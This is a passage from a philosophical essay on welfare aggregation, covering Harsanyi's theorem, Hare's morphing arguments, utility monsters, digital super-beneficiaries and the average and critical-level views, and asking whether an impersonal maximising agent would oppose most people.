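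Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi needs the further premise that a lottery is better for a person exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, any observer who meets the conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because before decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity.

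The dispute matters for whether Harsanyi justified utilitarianism, but much less for whether the agent is hostile. The square root of Ed's welfare rises whenever his welfare does, so an agent that adds up square roots still welcomes every gain to him. The theorem's other limits matter more. It assumes a fixed population, so it can't show that the agent has goodwill toward people like Ruth, who exist in only some of the outcomes. People can also reject its premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin mention Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that the expected-utility conditions are questionable for a social observer. Someone rejects independence, one of those conditions, if they think it better to toss a coin for a school place than to give it to Ida, even though either child would benefit equally.

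### Better for each in expectation

The Pareto condition is also open to dispute. Suppose an agent can either give Dora and Ed 4 units each for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives 10 units to one of them and nothing to the other.

| | Dora | Ed | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Coin lands heads | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin lands tails | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The coin gives Dora and Ed an expected welfare of 5 each. If expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for someone, the coin is better for each of them than a certain 4. Strong Pareto requires the agent to toss it, and a maximiser would do so.

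Now suppose an agent cares about equality of results, and values each outcome at the total minus *k* times the gap between the two people. The sure thing is worth 8, and the coin is worth 10 − 10*k* however it lands. If *k* is above 0.2, the agent will choose the sure thing, even though it is worse in expectation for both Dora and Ed. On this comparison, the maximiser looks like the better friend to both.

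Egalitarians have replies. Greaves grants that anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on prospects. She also cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's paper *Decide as you would with full information!* The principle in the title is easy to apply here, because this egalitarian agent already knows that whichever way the coin landed, it would wish it had chosen the sure thing. It therefore seems odd to toss the coin merely because the agent doesn't yet know who will lose.

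Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of each person's life and the separateness of different people. If Dora were alone, we could weigh her chance of 10 against her risk of 0 for her own sake. With Ed there too, the coin is certain to give one of them 10 and the other 0, and the winner's gain does nothing for the loser.

One can also deny that the coin is better for each person. Suppose welfare has diminishing value under risk, so that, for example, a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A certain 4 then gives Dora a utility of 2, while the coin gives her only about 1.6. The sure thing is better for both people, so there is no conflict with strong Pareto. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome found it implausible at first sight that everybody should be willing to play double-or-quits with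 their welfare.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that some forms of egalitarianism and prioritarianism, along with moral theories that include constraints on harming, are mistaken when they tell us not to do what is best in expectation for everybody. He reasons that it is fine to act in the expected interests of an individual we are dealing with, and that many dealings with individuals may together make up a dealing with a group.

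Suppose Dora and Ed live on separate islands, and a coin will be tossed on Wednesday. On Monday the agent turns down 4 units for Dora and instead bets on heads for her, which would win her 10. On Tuesday it turns down 4 units for Ed and bets on tails for him in the same toss, which would win him 10. Each bet raises the expected welfare of the only person it affects. But together the bets have the same outcomes as the coin toss in the table, so anyone who objects to that toss has to explain what was wrong with Monday's bet or Tuesday's.

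An egalitarian can answer that Tuesday's bet also affected equality between Ed and Dora. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* contrasts cases where we consider one person's fate without regard to how others fare with cases involving two people. By Tuesday, betting on tails for Ed ensured that he and Dora would end up 10 units apart. This answer is consistent, but it means telling Ed that he must forgo a good bet because of someone on another island whom the bet neither helps nor harms. Hare seems right that this is hard to justify as kindness to Ed, though an egalitarian never claimed that only kindness to Ed mattered.

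### The person in the gorilla suit

Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) applies the same idea to killing. He begins with what Chappell, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes as minimal benevolence: a decent person sees an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason, though not always a decisive one, to prefer the improved outcome. Minimal benevolence doesn't determine what to do when people's interests conflict. Hare admits that a decent person might have no preference between saving Andy in three hours and saving Ben in two and a half, even though they'd rather save either man sooner.

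Hare therefore looks first at cases where the agent doesn't know who is who. Suppose rowing left saves one man in three hours, rowing right saves another in two and a half, and each man is equally likely to be on either side. Rowing right then gives both men better prospects. Hare's principle, Prospectism, is to prefer the option with better prospects. Under its rival, Deferentialism, the agent may defer to the attitude they would have if they knew everything, which here is no preference. Hare calls the choice between the two principles a difficult, open problem, but he favours Prospectism because he sees a reason to row right and none to row left.

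Harman (2015), reviewing the book in *Ethics*, recounts a more alarming case. You have just rescued one of three people, Amy, Brian and Celia, and the other two are stranded on a distant island. You can get enough fuel to reach them only by killing the person on your boat and burning the body. That person is taped into a gorilla suit, so you can't tell which of the three it is. If you kill the person, Amy has a 1/3 chance of a quick, painless death and a 2/3 chance of a long life. If you don't, she has a 2/3 chance of a slow, painful death and a 1/3 chance of a long life. The same odds apply to Brian and Celia. Hare concludes that if you care about all three you will kill the person in the suit, and that any reluctance must come from a self-centred wish not to be the one who kills.

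Harman replies that we can give the person in the suit a name, say Sam, and that killing Sam doesn't give Sam a 2/3 chance of survival. This objection is powerful, but it may also rule out offering a vaccine that protects a million people and will kill one of them. We can name that person too, and vaccinating doesn't improve their chances. Few people think this makes it wrong to offer the vaccine.

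In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) distinguishes objective risk from risk that merely reflects our ignorance, and would discount people's complaints only by the first. This could help Harman. Who is in the suit is already settled, so Sam's 2/3 chance reflects only the captain's ignorance, whereas it may not yet be settled who will react badly to a vaccine. But sometimes that is settled too, by a gene that nobody has tested for, and it would be strange if the ethics of vaccination depended on whether there was such a gene.

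Perhaps one could keep the constraint against killing in ordinary cases and lift it when killing is in everyone's expected interest. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) argues that this compromise faces serious problems when an agent has to make several decisions over time. An online essay, *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, describes the basic case, in which pushing one hidden person off a track cuts everyone's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

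Time could cause trouble, because the captain in Hare's story might learn who is in the gorilla suit before acting. Suppose the tape on the suit gives way. If the face inside is Amy's, killing her is no longer in her expected interest, so the constraint applies again. The same would be true if the face were Brian's or Celia's. The captain therefore has a reason not to look, even though looking would take no effort and would reveal who is inside. Kowalczyk thinks we have to choose between commonsense constraints and a more consequentialist morality, and suggests choosing the latter.

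### Morphing one person into another

So far Hare's argument works only when the captain does not know whether Amy is on the boat. To extend it to cases where the captain knows that she is, Hare uses what he calls morphing sequences, which are imagined series of possible states of affairs across which people change smoothly into other people. Most philosophers accept that it can make sense to impose a burden on someone for the sake of a greater benefit to the same person, but many think it dubious to do so for a greater benefit to someone else. Hare (2009), in *The ethics of morphing*, uses these sequences to defend the second kind of trade-off.

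Harman's series for the boat case starts with the world where the captain spares Amy and ends with the one where the captain kills her.

| | Who has the long life | Who dies now | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Amy | Brian | Celia, who dies now |
| A world halfway along | Someone half like Amy, half like Brian | Someone half like Brian, half like Amy | Someone like Celia, who lives some years longer |
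| Last world | Brian | Amy | Celia, who has a long life |

Each world differs slightly from the one before. The long-lived person is a little more like Brian, the person who dies now is a little more like Amy, and Celia lives a little longer. Hare assumes that anyone could have been very slightly different from how they are, so neighbouring worlds count as containing the same people. Somebody gains and nobody loses from each world to the next, so a kind person prefers each world to the one before it. If rational preferences are transitive, a kind person prefers the last world to the first, and will kill Amy.

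The same method leads to what Hare calls anonymous benevolence. An anonymously benevolent person prefers one outcome to another if the best-off position, the second-best and so on down are all at least as good as in the other outcome and some are better, no matter who occupies them. Chappell stresses that this is radical because it leaves no room for partiality to friends and family.

Harman doubts the step from preference to action. The worlds in the middle of the series are not options the captain has, so ranking them means comparing what one does in quite different predicaments, which she thinks is an odd thing to ask of anyone. Suppose you were asked whether you would rather cut off Joe's arm because only that will save his life, or cheat him out of a job he really wants. Joe is better off in the case where you cheat him, but only the amputation is right.

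A decent person who would rather act rightly will stop preferring the next world in the series once it involves killing. Hare replies that this person is too concerned with their own conduct. A decent person who would rather things went well for Joe may accept every step of the series but refuse to act on the preference, thinking "I wish I could help, but it would be wrong." Hare finds it irrational to separate preference from action like this, and Harman grants that it makes preference surprisingly irrelevant to action. But this second position considerably weakens the charge of hostility, because it implies that somebody can, out of kindness alone, prefer the world in which Amy dies. The only remaining dispute is whether they may bring that world about.

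Chappell objects to the preferences themselves. Imagine a series of possible worlds in which your baby gradually becomes a slightly happier stranger. One of these worlds is the last that still contains your baby, and it seems reasonable to prefer it to the next one because you love her. Hare replies that somebody deliberating properly should set aside which world is actual and ask what they would then favour. Chappell answers with a mother who loves her deaf son Dale but comes to suspect that a demon planted her memories of him, and that her real son is the happier Hamish. She could still reasonably hope that Dale is real. In correspondence with Chappell, Hare pointed out that the mother herself would find this hope inexplicable. Chappell agrees that it is odd but isn't convinced that it is unreasonable or indecent.

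Chappell also questions transitivity. Suppose A and B are similar enough to be the same person, as are B and C, but A and C are too different. B is better off than A, and C is better off than B. We may favour B's world over A's for A's sake, and C's world over B's for B's sake. If the only options are A's world and C's world, however, nobody is better off in C's, and someone with person-affecting views need not favour it. Hare holds that adding or removing an option you wouldn't choose anyway shouldn't change your choice. Chappell replies that B's world is relevant because its availability makes choosing A's world inconsiderate to A and makes C's world better for somebody. This seems the more damaging of his two objections, since it is compatible with kindness to each person and requires rejecting only the claim that small kindnesses always add up to a large one.

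Harman adds that the method demands too much. Hare uses it to argue that a woman with German measles should wait a few months to conceive, so that she has a healthy child instead of a sick one. By the same reasoning, a woman who could conceive a healthy child now would be morally indecent if she didn't wait to conceive one with some special extra benefit.

Hare accepts two limits. He argues that no one can take a benevolent attitude toward everyone if there are infinitely many people. And if the captain knows a great deal about Amy and Brian, their lives may seem too different in kind for either to be better, and then no series of small improvements leads from one to the other. As Harman puts it, Amy is safe if you know enough about her. But an impersonal maximiser assigns a number to every life, so learning more about Amy could save her only if it changed those numbers.

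## When the total rises while most people lose

An agent can have goodwill toward everyone and still choose an outcome in which nearly everyone loses. Whether an impersonal maximiser would do so depends on how much welfare different people get from what it distributes. Suppose it has 100 units of a resource such as food or money to divide among a fixed group of people. Because the group is fixed, the total, average and critical-level views agree about which division is best.

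### One person in a hundred

In a group of 100 people, 99 have a welfare of √r when they have r units of the resource. Their returns diminish, because the first unit raises a person's welfare from 0 to 1, but raising it to 2 takes three more. The hundredth person, Victor, has a welfare of 20√r. If everyone gets 1 unit, the 99 have a welfare of 1 each and Victor has 20, so the total is 119.

The maximiser can raise the total by giving Victor more. Marginal utility is the rate at which a person's welfare rises as they get more of the resource. Here it is 1 ÷ (2√r) for each of the 99 and 20 ÷ (2√r) for Victor. While Victor's is higher, moving a little to him adds more welfare than the others lose. The two rates are equal when he has 400 times as much as each of the others, since the square root of 400 is 20. If each of them has x units, 99x + 400x = 100, so x is about 0.2 and Victor has about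 80 units. His welfare is then about 179, everyone else's has fallen from 1 to about 0.45, and the total is about 223.

Premise 2 of the argument for hostility is troubling only if a single outcome that the maximiser would choose is bad for most people. Victor's case meets that condition, because 99 out of 100 people end up with less than half the welfare they would have had with equal shares.

The size of the loss depends on how unusual Victor is.

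| Victor's welfare from r units | Units he gets | Welfare of each other person | Total with equal shares | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √r | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2√r | 3.9 | 0.99 | 101 | 101.5 |
| 5√r | 20.2 | 0.90 | 104 | 111.4 |
| 20√r | 80.2 | 0.45 | 119 | 223.4 |
| 100√r | 99.0 | 0.10 | 199 | 1,004.9 |

If Victor is even slightly better than the other 99 people at turning resources into welfare, the maximiser opposes all of them. But if he is only twice as good, they each lose between 1 and 2 per cent, so the number of people an agent opposes is a poor measure of how much they have to fear from it.

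For most people to lose, the efficient people also have to be a minority. If 99 people had a welfare of 20√r and only one had √r, the maximiser would cut that one person's welfare from 1 to about 0.05, and the other 99 would gain slightly.

The starting point matters too. If Victor began with all 100 units, the maximiser would take about 20 of them and share them among the 99 people who had nothing. The final division would be the same as before, but those 99 people would be better off than when they started.

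### When the maximiser sides with the majority

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of √r, where r is the number of units they hold. Nine of them hold 1 unit each and the tenth holds 91, so total welfare is 9 + √91, or about 18.5. The maximiser would give everyone 10 units, raising total welfare to about 31.6. The nine would each go from a welfare of 1 to about 3.2, while the tenth would drop from about 9.5 to 3.2.

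The maximiser would favour equal shares even if redistribution were very wasteful. If only 35 of the 100 units were left, each person would have 3.5 units and a welfare of about 1.87, and the total would still be slightly higher than at the start. The maximiser would also take from the rich person if the ten people were not exactly alike. If his welfare from r units were 2√r, it would leave him about 31 units and give each of the others about 7.7. He would have to get more than nine times as much welfare as they do from the same number of units for the maximiser to let him keep all 91.

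The maximiser adds up welfare the same way in both cases. It opposes the majority in the first because one person gets far more welfare than others from the same resources, and it helps the majority in the second because one person has far more resources than he can put to good use. Showing that a maximiser would oppose most people therefore requires a claim about how people differ, in addition to the fact that it adds up their welfare.

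In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) points out that maximising total welfare makes everyone equally well off when they all have the same utility function, but that this result is fragile. He calls it "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the maximiser equalises what each person would gain from a little more, and equalises how well off they are only by accident. Sen adds that people obviously differ, since some are easier to please than others.

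His example is a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any level of income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If their utilities from income r are √r and 2√r, and there are 100 units of income to share, the maximiser gives the wizard 80 and the disabled person 20. The disabled person then has less income, as well as getting less utility from any given amount.

Sen acknowledges that a person with low total utility need not have low marginal utility. Suppose instead that the disabled person must spend the first 20 units on equipment and then gets as much from the rest as anyone. If each person had 50 units, a further unit would do more for her than for the other person, so the maximiser gives her 60 and the other person 40. Her disability would then bring her extra help, but Sen objects that nothing in the theory guarantees this. He adds that even someone who cares only about utility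 can give weight to who is worst off as well as to who would gain most, while the maximiser considers only who would gain most.

### An equal chance of being anyone

An impartial observer like Harsanyi's, who has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people in Victor's case and cares only about expected welfare, would choose the division that maximises the total. Their expected welfare would be about 2.23 under that division, compared with 1.19 under equal shares.

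The gamble is very lopsided, though, with a 99% chance of falling from 1 to 0.45 and a 1% chance of rising from 20 to 179. An observer whose utility is the square root of their welfare would prefer equal shares, which give an expected utility of about 1.03, compared with about 0.80 for the maximiser's division.

Economists describe such an observer as choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", and they have found the same tension in more general models. In *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority* (2008), Moreno-Ternero and Roemer added objective comparisons between persons to Harsanyi's model and found that the observer would choose distributions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the less able. In *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* (2001), Roemer obtained a function by which resources should move from disabled to able people. He took this as a reason to be wary of the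 veil, but a utilitarian could instead become wary of the priority view.

This would be a fairly good answer to the 99 who lose if there had been a real lottery. Suppose all 100 people began with a welfare of √r, and a treatment that only one of them could receive would change that person's welfare to 20√r. If they drew lots for the treatment and agreed to divide the resource as the maximiser recommends, each would have a 1 per cent chance of winning. But in the original case Victor was always the efficient one, and nobody else had a chance of being him. Sen thinks it is far from obvious that prudent choice under imagined ignorance is an adequate basis for moral judgements about real situations.

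The separateness of people's lives is also a difficulty here. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of Utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which is unpleasant but spares the same person greater harm later. The 99, however, will never enjoy any of Victor's welfare.

The equal-chance argument works better against a charge of bias, since the maximiser would have made the same division if Dora had been the efficient one and Victor had been ordinary. But the maximiser still opposes the 99, and they still lose.

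### Nozick's utility monster

Victor's neighbours keep about a fifth of an equal share because his returns diminish. Once he has 80 units, the next one would do just as much good elsewhere. If he instead gained 20 units of welfare from every unit of the resource, however much he already had, the maximiser would move resources to him until each neighbour had only 1/1,600 of a unit. Their welfare would fall to 0.025 each, Victor's would rise to almost 2,000, and the total would be about 2,001.

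The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar example against utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters" that gain enormously more from any sacrifice people make for them than those people lose. He objected that the theory seems, unacceptably, to require that we all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

A common reply, from Derek Parfit, is that nobody can imagine such a creature. To outweigh billions of people living in misery, the monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than the best human life. Perhaps we reject the sacrifice only because we are picturing a much less valuable life, such as that of a very happy person.

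This reply has some force against the most extreme monster, but it does not remove the underlying problem. Ponthiere (2025), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, defines a utility monster by how sensitive its welfare is to resources, not by how much welfare it has. Suppose the Victor with diminishing returns also has a painful illness that lowers his welfare by 200 units whatever he owns. The illness does not change how much he gains from an extra unit of resources, so the maximiser still gives him about 80. His welfare ends up at about −21, far below that of anyone who gave up resources for him. We can therefore see why the maximiser favours him without having to imagine a magnificent life.

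Ponthiere also argues that a large group can have the same effect as a single utility monster, and that long-lived people are natural candidates because longevity makes welfare more sensitive to resources. Suppose half of a population live 40 per cent longer than the other half, and that a year's spending produces welfare in the same way for everyone. The maximiser equalises spending per year of life, so each short-lived person receives about 83 per cent of an equal share, which few people would call predation. The differences between ordinary people may be too small to produce anything resembling Nozick's example, even where they lead the maximiser to favour a minority.

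### Digital minds

The differences might be much larger if some minds were not biological. In their draft *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They avoid the word "monster" because they consider it pejorative. They distinguish a super-beneficiary from a super-patient, whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than human beings. Only the first concept is relevant to an impersonal maximiser, which counts each unit of welfare equally.

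Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious, and describe nine ways in which digital minds might gain more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these apply on almost any theory of welfare. Software is easy to copy, so a few digital minds could quickly become a vast population. They might also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware also operates millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, living through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

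Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment. They might even create pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or sexual act improves them nearly as much, so natural selection favoured intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure.

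If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could want things that are trivially easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. It might also have preferences of superhuman strength, though comparing the strength of different beings' preferences is difficult. On theories that list several goods, digital minds could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements. They could also differ from us in size. As minds get larger, welfare might grow more slowly than the resources they need, in which case many tiny minds would be the most efficient, or faster, which would favour a few giant ones. The most efficient size is unlikely to be exactly ours.

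None of this shows that such minds will exist, and several of the routes are speculative. But the argument needs only one route to work, so having many makes it stronger. Two of them also remove the protection that Victor's neighbours had. Twice the resources could support twice as many copies, and the authors expect the gains from running a mind faster to be nearly proportional to the cost until speeds approach the limits of technology.

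The phrase "most people" becomes ambiguous if digital minds can be copied and count as people. If they vastly outnumbered humans, a maximiser that gave everything to them would favour the majority of people at the expense of most or all humans. That would still matter a great deal to the eight billion humans alive today.

### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom think that if super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism straightforwardly implies that we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. Because both groups already exist, this verdict does not depend on the further questions raised by creating such beings to replace people.

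They do not recommend acting on it. They compare three policies: (A) all resources go to humans, (B) all go to super-beneficiaries, and (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, C might be over 90 per cent as desirable as A, because digital minds could make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be enough for people to flourish. Settling on C in advance looks attractive as a hedge against moral error, a compromise between moral outlooks, or practical politics.

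These are good reasons for people who are unsure of their values or have to share power with others. An impersonal maximiser that was certain of the total view and faced no resistance would still prefer B. It would take even the last 0.01 per cent of resources from humans, because super-beneficiaries would produce more welfare with it. It would accept C only if enforcing B reduced total welfare, or if humans were useful in some other way. Human survival would then depend on a calculation that could easily change. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" discusses a version of this danger, since the compromise would have to hold after digital minds had outnumbered and outpaced us. It suggests, among other things, creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the compromise.

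The conflict remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income for rapidly multiplying digital minds would exhaust public funds and push payments below what a human needs to live. Equal votes would give the new minds control of taxation and property. Many non-utilitarians would therefore have to choose between privileges for humans and limits on how fast digital minds reproduce.

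A philosopher could instead try to build a human share into the theory of value. FSH, a postdoctoral researcher at Hong Kong University, does this in a draft on "Group Prioritarianism", which gives extra weight to groups with less welfare. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources, and the value of an outcome is the square root of their total welfare plus the square root of humanity's. The best division then gives humans about 0.1 per cent of the resources. If super-beneficiaries get 10,000 times as much welfare per unit, humans get about 0.01 per cent, the same as under policy C. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half.

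The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of function and on how one counts groups. If there were two kinds of super-beneficiary, each 1,000 times as efficient as humans, counting them as two groups rather than one would cut humanity's share under the square-root version from about 0.1 to about 0.05 per cent. FSH accepts that the theory needs an account of which groups matter, and suggests looking for features that explain large differences in welfare. Even with such an account, the theory protects humanity as a group but does not explain why Dora in particular should keep what she has.

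### Does the monster mislead us?

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, argues that the intuition against Nozick's utility monster is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it seems. He sets aside the complaints that utilitarianism demands too much and that it violates rights, since many other examples raise these. Nozick's case is special because one individual's interests outweigh everybody else's.

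He then offers two explanations of why this seems absurd. The first is that there may be a limit to how well a life can go. It would be foolish to give up 50 more good years for an even chance of 100 more or immediate death, which suggests that the second 50 years are worth less than the first. Chappell thinks this may be because people can complete the projects that matter most to them within a normal lifespan. If each life's welfare has a limit, sacrificing everyone to a single happy creature would not maximise total welfare, and utilitarians can agree that it would be terrible.

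A limit of this kind would also weaken some routes to super-beneficiary status, especially running minds faster and giving them more intense pleasures, but it wouldn't affect copying. A billion digital minds, each with a good life of ordinary length, could outweigh a much smaller number of humans without any one mind exceeding the limit. Parfit noticed that a large population can have the same effect as a utility monster, and a large population is conceivable.

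Chappell's second explanation is that we give priority to the worse off. He tests it by imagining an extremely long-lived monster that cannot be killed and starts out in constant agony. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this creature a year of torture. If nobody yet owns the resources, Chappell finds it very plausible that the creature should get them all. He admits that this is much less obvious if people would have to give up what they already have, and perhaps die. But he thinks utilitarians can defend it even then, because the fact that we happen to hold the resources is a poor reason to let the creature's agony continue.

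The suffering monster shows that one individual's interests can outweigh those of many others. It does less to defend Nozick's original monster, because a maximiser treats relief from agony and additional bliss alike if they are equally large. Someone who would make sacrifices for the suffering monster but not for Nozick's therefore disagrees with the maximiser. Chappell replies that this is only the familiar disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians, which utilitarians already know how to live with.

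The disagreement can still be large in practice. In Victor's original case, an agent that maximised the sum of the square roots of people's welfare would give Victor about 7 units instead of 80, and the others would keep about 97 per cent of their welfare.

Some people think we already accept utility monsters when we are the monsters. The online essay *Humans are utility monsters* observes that nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to all the squirrels in the valley. If we justify this by our richer mental lives, it is awkward to object when a being with a still richer mental life treats us the same way. One commenter replies that a creature's capacity for enjoyment gives nobody else a reason to value that enjoyment so highly, but this rejects impartial concern for welfare altogether. A better answer is that people who ignore the squirrels are not maximising welfare impartially,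 since that would require counting every squirrel and might mean cancelling the dam.

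## When a person's existence lowers the aggregate

Victor's 99 neighbours lose most of what equal shares would have given them, but a maximiser with the total view does not want them gone. Each neighbour has a welfare of about 0.45 and, by using some of the resource, reduces the other people's combined welfare by about 0.22. Each neighbour's existence therefore raises the total by about 0.22, but it lowers the average. If any one neighbour had never existed and the maximiser had divided the 100 units among the remaining 99 people, average welfare would be about 2.25 instead of 2.23. A maximiser with the average view would prefer that outcome, whichever neighbour was absent.

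### What one person adds

The earlier formulas for adding a person with welfare *w* left everyone else's welfare unchanged. Now let *E* be the net effect of the person's existence on the others' welfare. Suppose that N people exist, including this one, and that the others would have had an average welfare of M without them. The person then changes the value of the outcome by:

- total view: *w* + *E*
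- critical-level view: *w* + *E* − α
- average view: (*w* + *E* − M) ÷ N

The person's existence is an improvement only if *w* + *E* exceeds zero on the total view, α on the critical-level view and M on the average view.

Suppose ten people do not affect one another. Nine of them, including Dora, each have a welfare of 5, and the tenth, Otto, has 55.

| | All ten | Without Dora | Without Otto | Otto alone |
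|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 | 95 | 45 | 55 |
| Average view | 10 | 10.6 | 5 | 55 |
| Critical-level view, α = 6 | 40 | 41 | −9 | 49 |

Dora's life is good for her and harms nobody, and on the total view it adds 5. On the other two views, the outcome would be better without her. The same is true of the other eight people at her level, so both views lead to existence opposition toward nine people in ten. If the critical level were 4, each of the nine would add 1 on the critical-level view, and that view would no longer lead to existence opposition toward them.

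The last column bears on premise 2 of the argument for hostility because Otto alone, an outcome that leaves out nine people in ten, beats the status quo on both views. Whether the maximiser would choose it depends on its other options. If it could instead raise the nine to a welfare of 50, the critical-level value would be 445, so an agent with that view would much rather help them. The average would be 50.5, which is less than the 55 for Otto alone, so an agent with the average view would still prefer Otto alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives a result of this kind as one reason few philosophers accept the average view.

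In real life Otto would probably depend on the other nine. If his welfare were only 9 without anyone to grow his food or treat his illnesses, their absence would lower the average from 10 to 9. Dora can also make up for her low welfare by benefiting others. Her existence improves the outcome if it adds more than 1 unit to the others' total welfare on the critical-level view, or more than 5 on the average view.

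Both views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people who suffer than people with good lives. Adding one person at −2 to the ten would lower the average to 8.9 and the critical-level value to 32. Adding nine people at 5 instead would lower them to 7.6 and 31. Thornley argues that critical-level views cannot avoid some conclusions of this sort.

One could soften the critical-level view by treating lives between zero and the critical level as neutral, as Gregory Kavka did. Critical-range views, which Thornley also criticises, hold instead that adding a life within a certain range makes the outcome neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. If Dora's welfare falls in that range, the agent prefers neither that she exist nor that she not exist.

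### Who is below the average?

Nine people in ten can be below average because only the total amounts above and below the average have to balance. Otto is 45 units above the average, which balances nine people who are each 5 units below it. In a population of a million, all but one could be below average. If instead nine people had a welfare of 15 and one had −35, the average would again be 10, but only one person in ten would be below it.

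The average view therefore threatens most people only if welfare is skewed the way incomes usually are, with a few people far above everyone else. Welfare may not be skewed that way, even if incomes are. Suppose three people earn $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million a year. Two of them earn less than the average of $370,000. But if every tenfold increase in income adds the same amount to welfare, the middle earner has exactly average welfare and only the lowest earner is below average. Nobody has measured welfare well enough to say which pattern holds for humanity.

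### Never born, or killed?

Preferring that Dora had never been born is different from preferring that she die now. Critics have often said that the average view recommends killing people who are less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, showed that whether it does depends on the order of the calculations.

One version of the view takes the average happiness of the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best lives today reach 10, and one man enjoys only 900. This version implies that we should kill him, because he lowers the average at every moment he is alive. A second version adds up the happiness in each life first and then averages over all lives in history. Killing the man lowers this average, because his life still counts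 and now contains less happiness.

Suppose Dora has had 3 of her 5 units so far and will have the other 2 if she lives. Killing her would leave her with a lifetime welfare of 3, so the average over lives would fall from 10 to 9.8, although it would have been 10.6 if she had never been born. The critical-level value would fall from 40 to 38, although it would have been 41 had she never been born. An agent that judges whole lives can thus regret that nine people in ten were ever born and still want all of them to live. But a maximiser would kill Dora if her death gave the others more than 2 units in total.

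In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) thinks that averaging over whole lives answers the objection about early death. He makes an exception for someone whose remaining life would be bad enough to lower their lifetime welfare, and many people would agree that an earlier death is better in that case.

An average over all lives in history includes the dead. Hurka imagines that past lives averaged 100,000 units of happiness and that future lives will average only 90,000 because winter has disappeared. The view then implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out, even though the children would have been extremely happy. Derek Parfit objected that, on such a view, research into the welfare of the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have a child.

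Including past lives in the average can also favour people living now. If 90 people had lived before our ten, each with a welfare of 2, the average of all 100 lives would be 2.8, and Dora's existence would raise it. If the 90 had each had a welfare of 20, the average would be 19, and she would lower it. The first case seems closer to human history, so most people alive today are probably above the average of all lives so far. But future people count too, and if they are numerous and much better off than us, most of us will be below the average of all lives.

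*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves that the average view converges with a critical-level view if the background population, made up of people nobody's choices can affect, is large enough. When almost everyone is in the background, M in the formula for the average view hardly changes whatever anyone does, so it works like a fixed critical level.

Grill wants to judge whether a new life lowers the aggregate without considering the welfare of the ancient Egyptians. He proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same year, then adding up the averages for all years. He also considers counting each life in every year it lasts, but finds that this would favour early deaths. In his example, two people are born in the same year. One lives for 80 years and has a lifetime welfare of 90. The other can live for 80 years with a welfare of 50, or die at 70 with a welfare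 of 48. The yearly averages add up to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80, but to 5,730 if they die at 70, because the average is then 90 for the last ten years. Counting each life only in its year of birth correctly makes the earlier death worse.

On Grill's view, Dora's birth would again count as a loss if our ten people were all born in the same year. Oddly, the view also implies that delaying a birth can make an outcome better even if everyone is worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben are born in the same year and have welfare levels of 10 and 2, which gives an average of 6. If Ben were born a year later and both were 1 unit worse off, the two yearly averages would be 9 and 1, and their sum would be 10, so this outcome would count as better than the first.

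### Views that count only suffering

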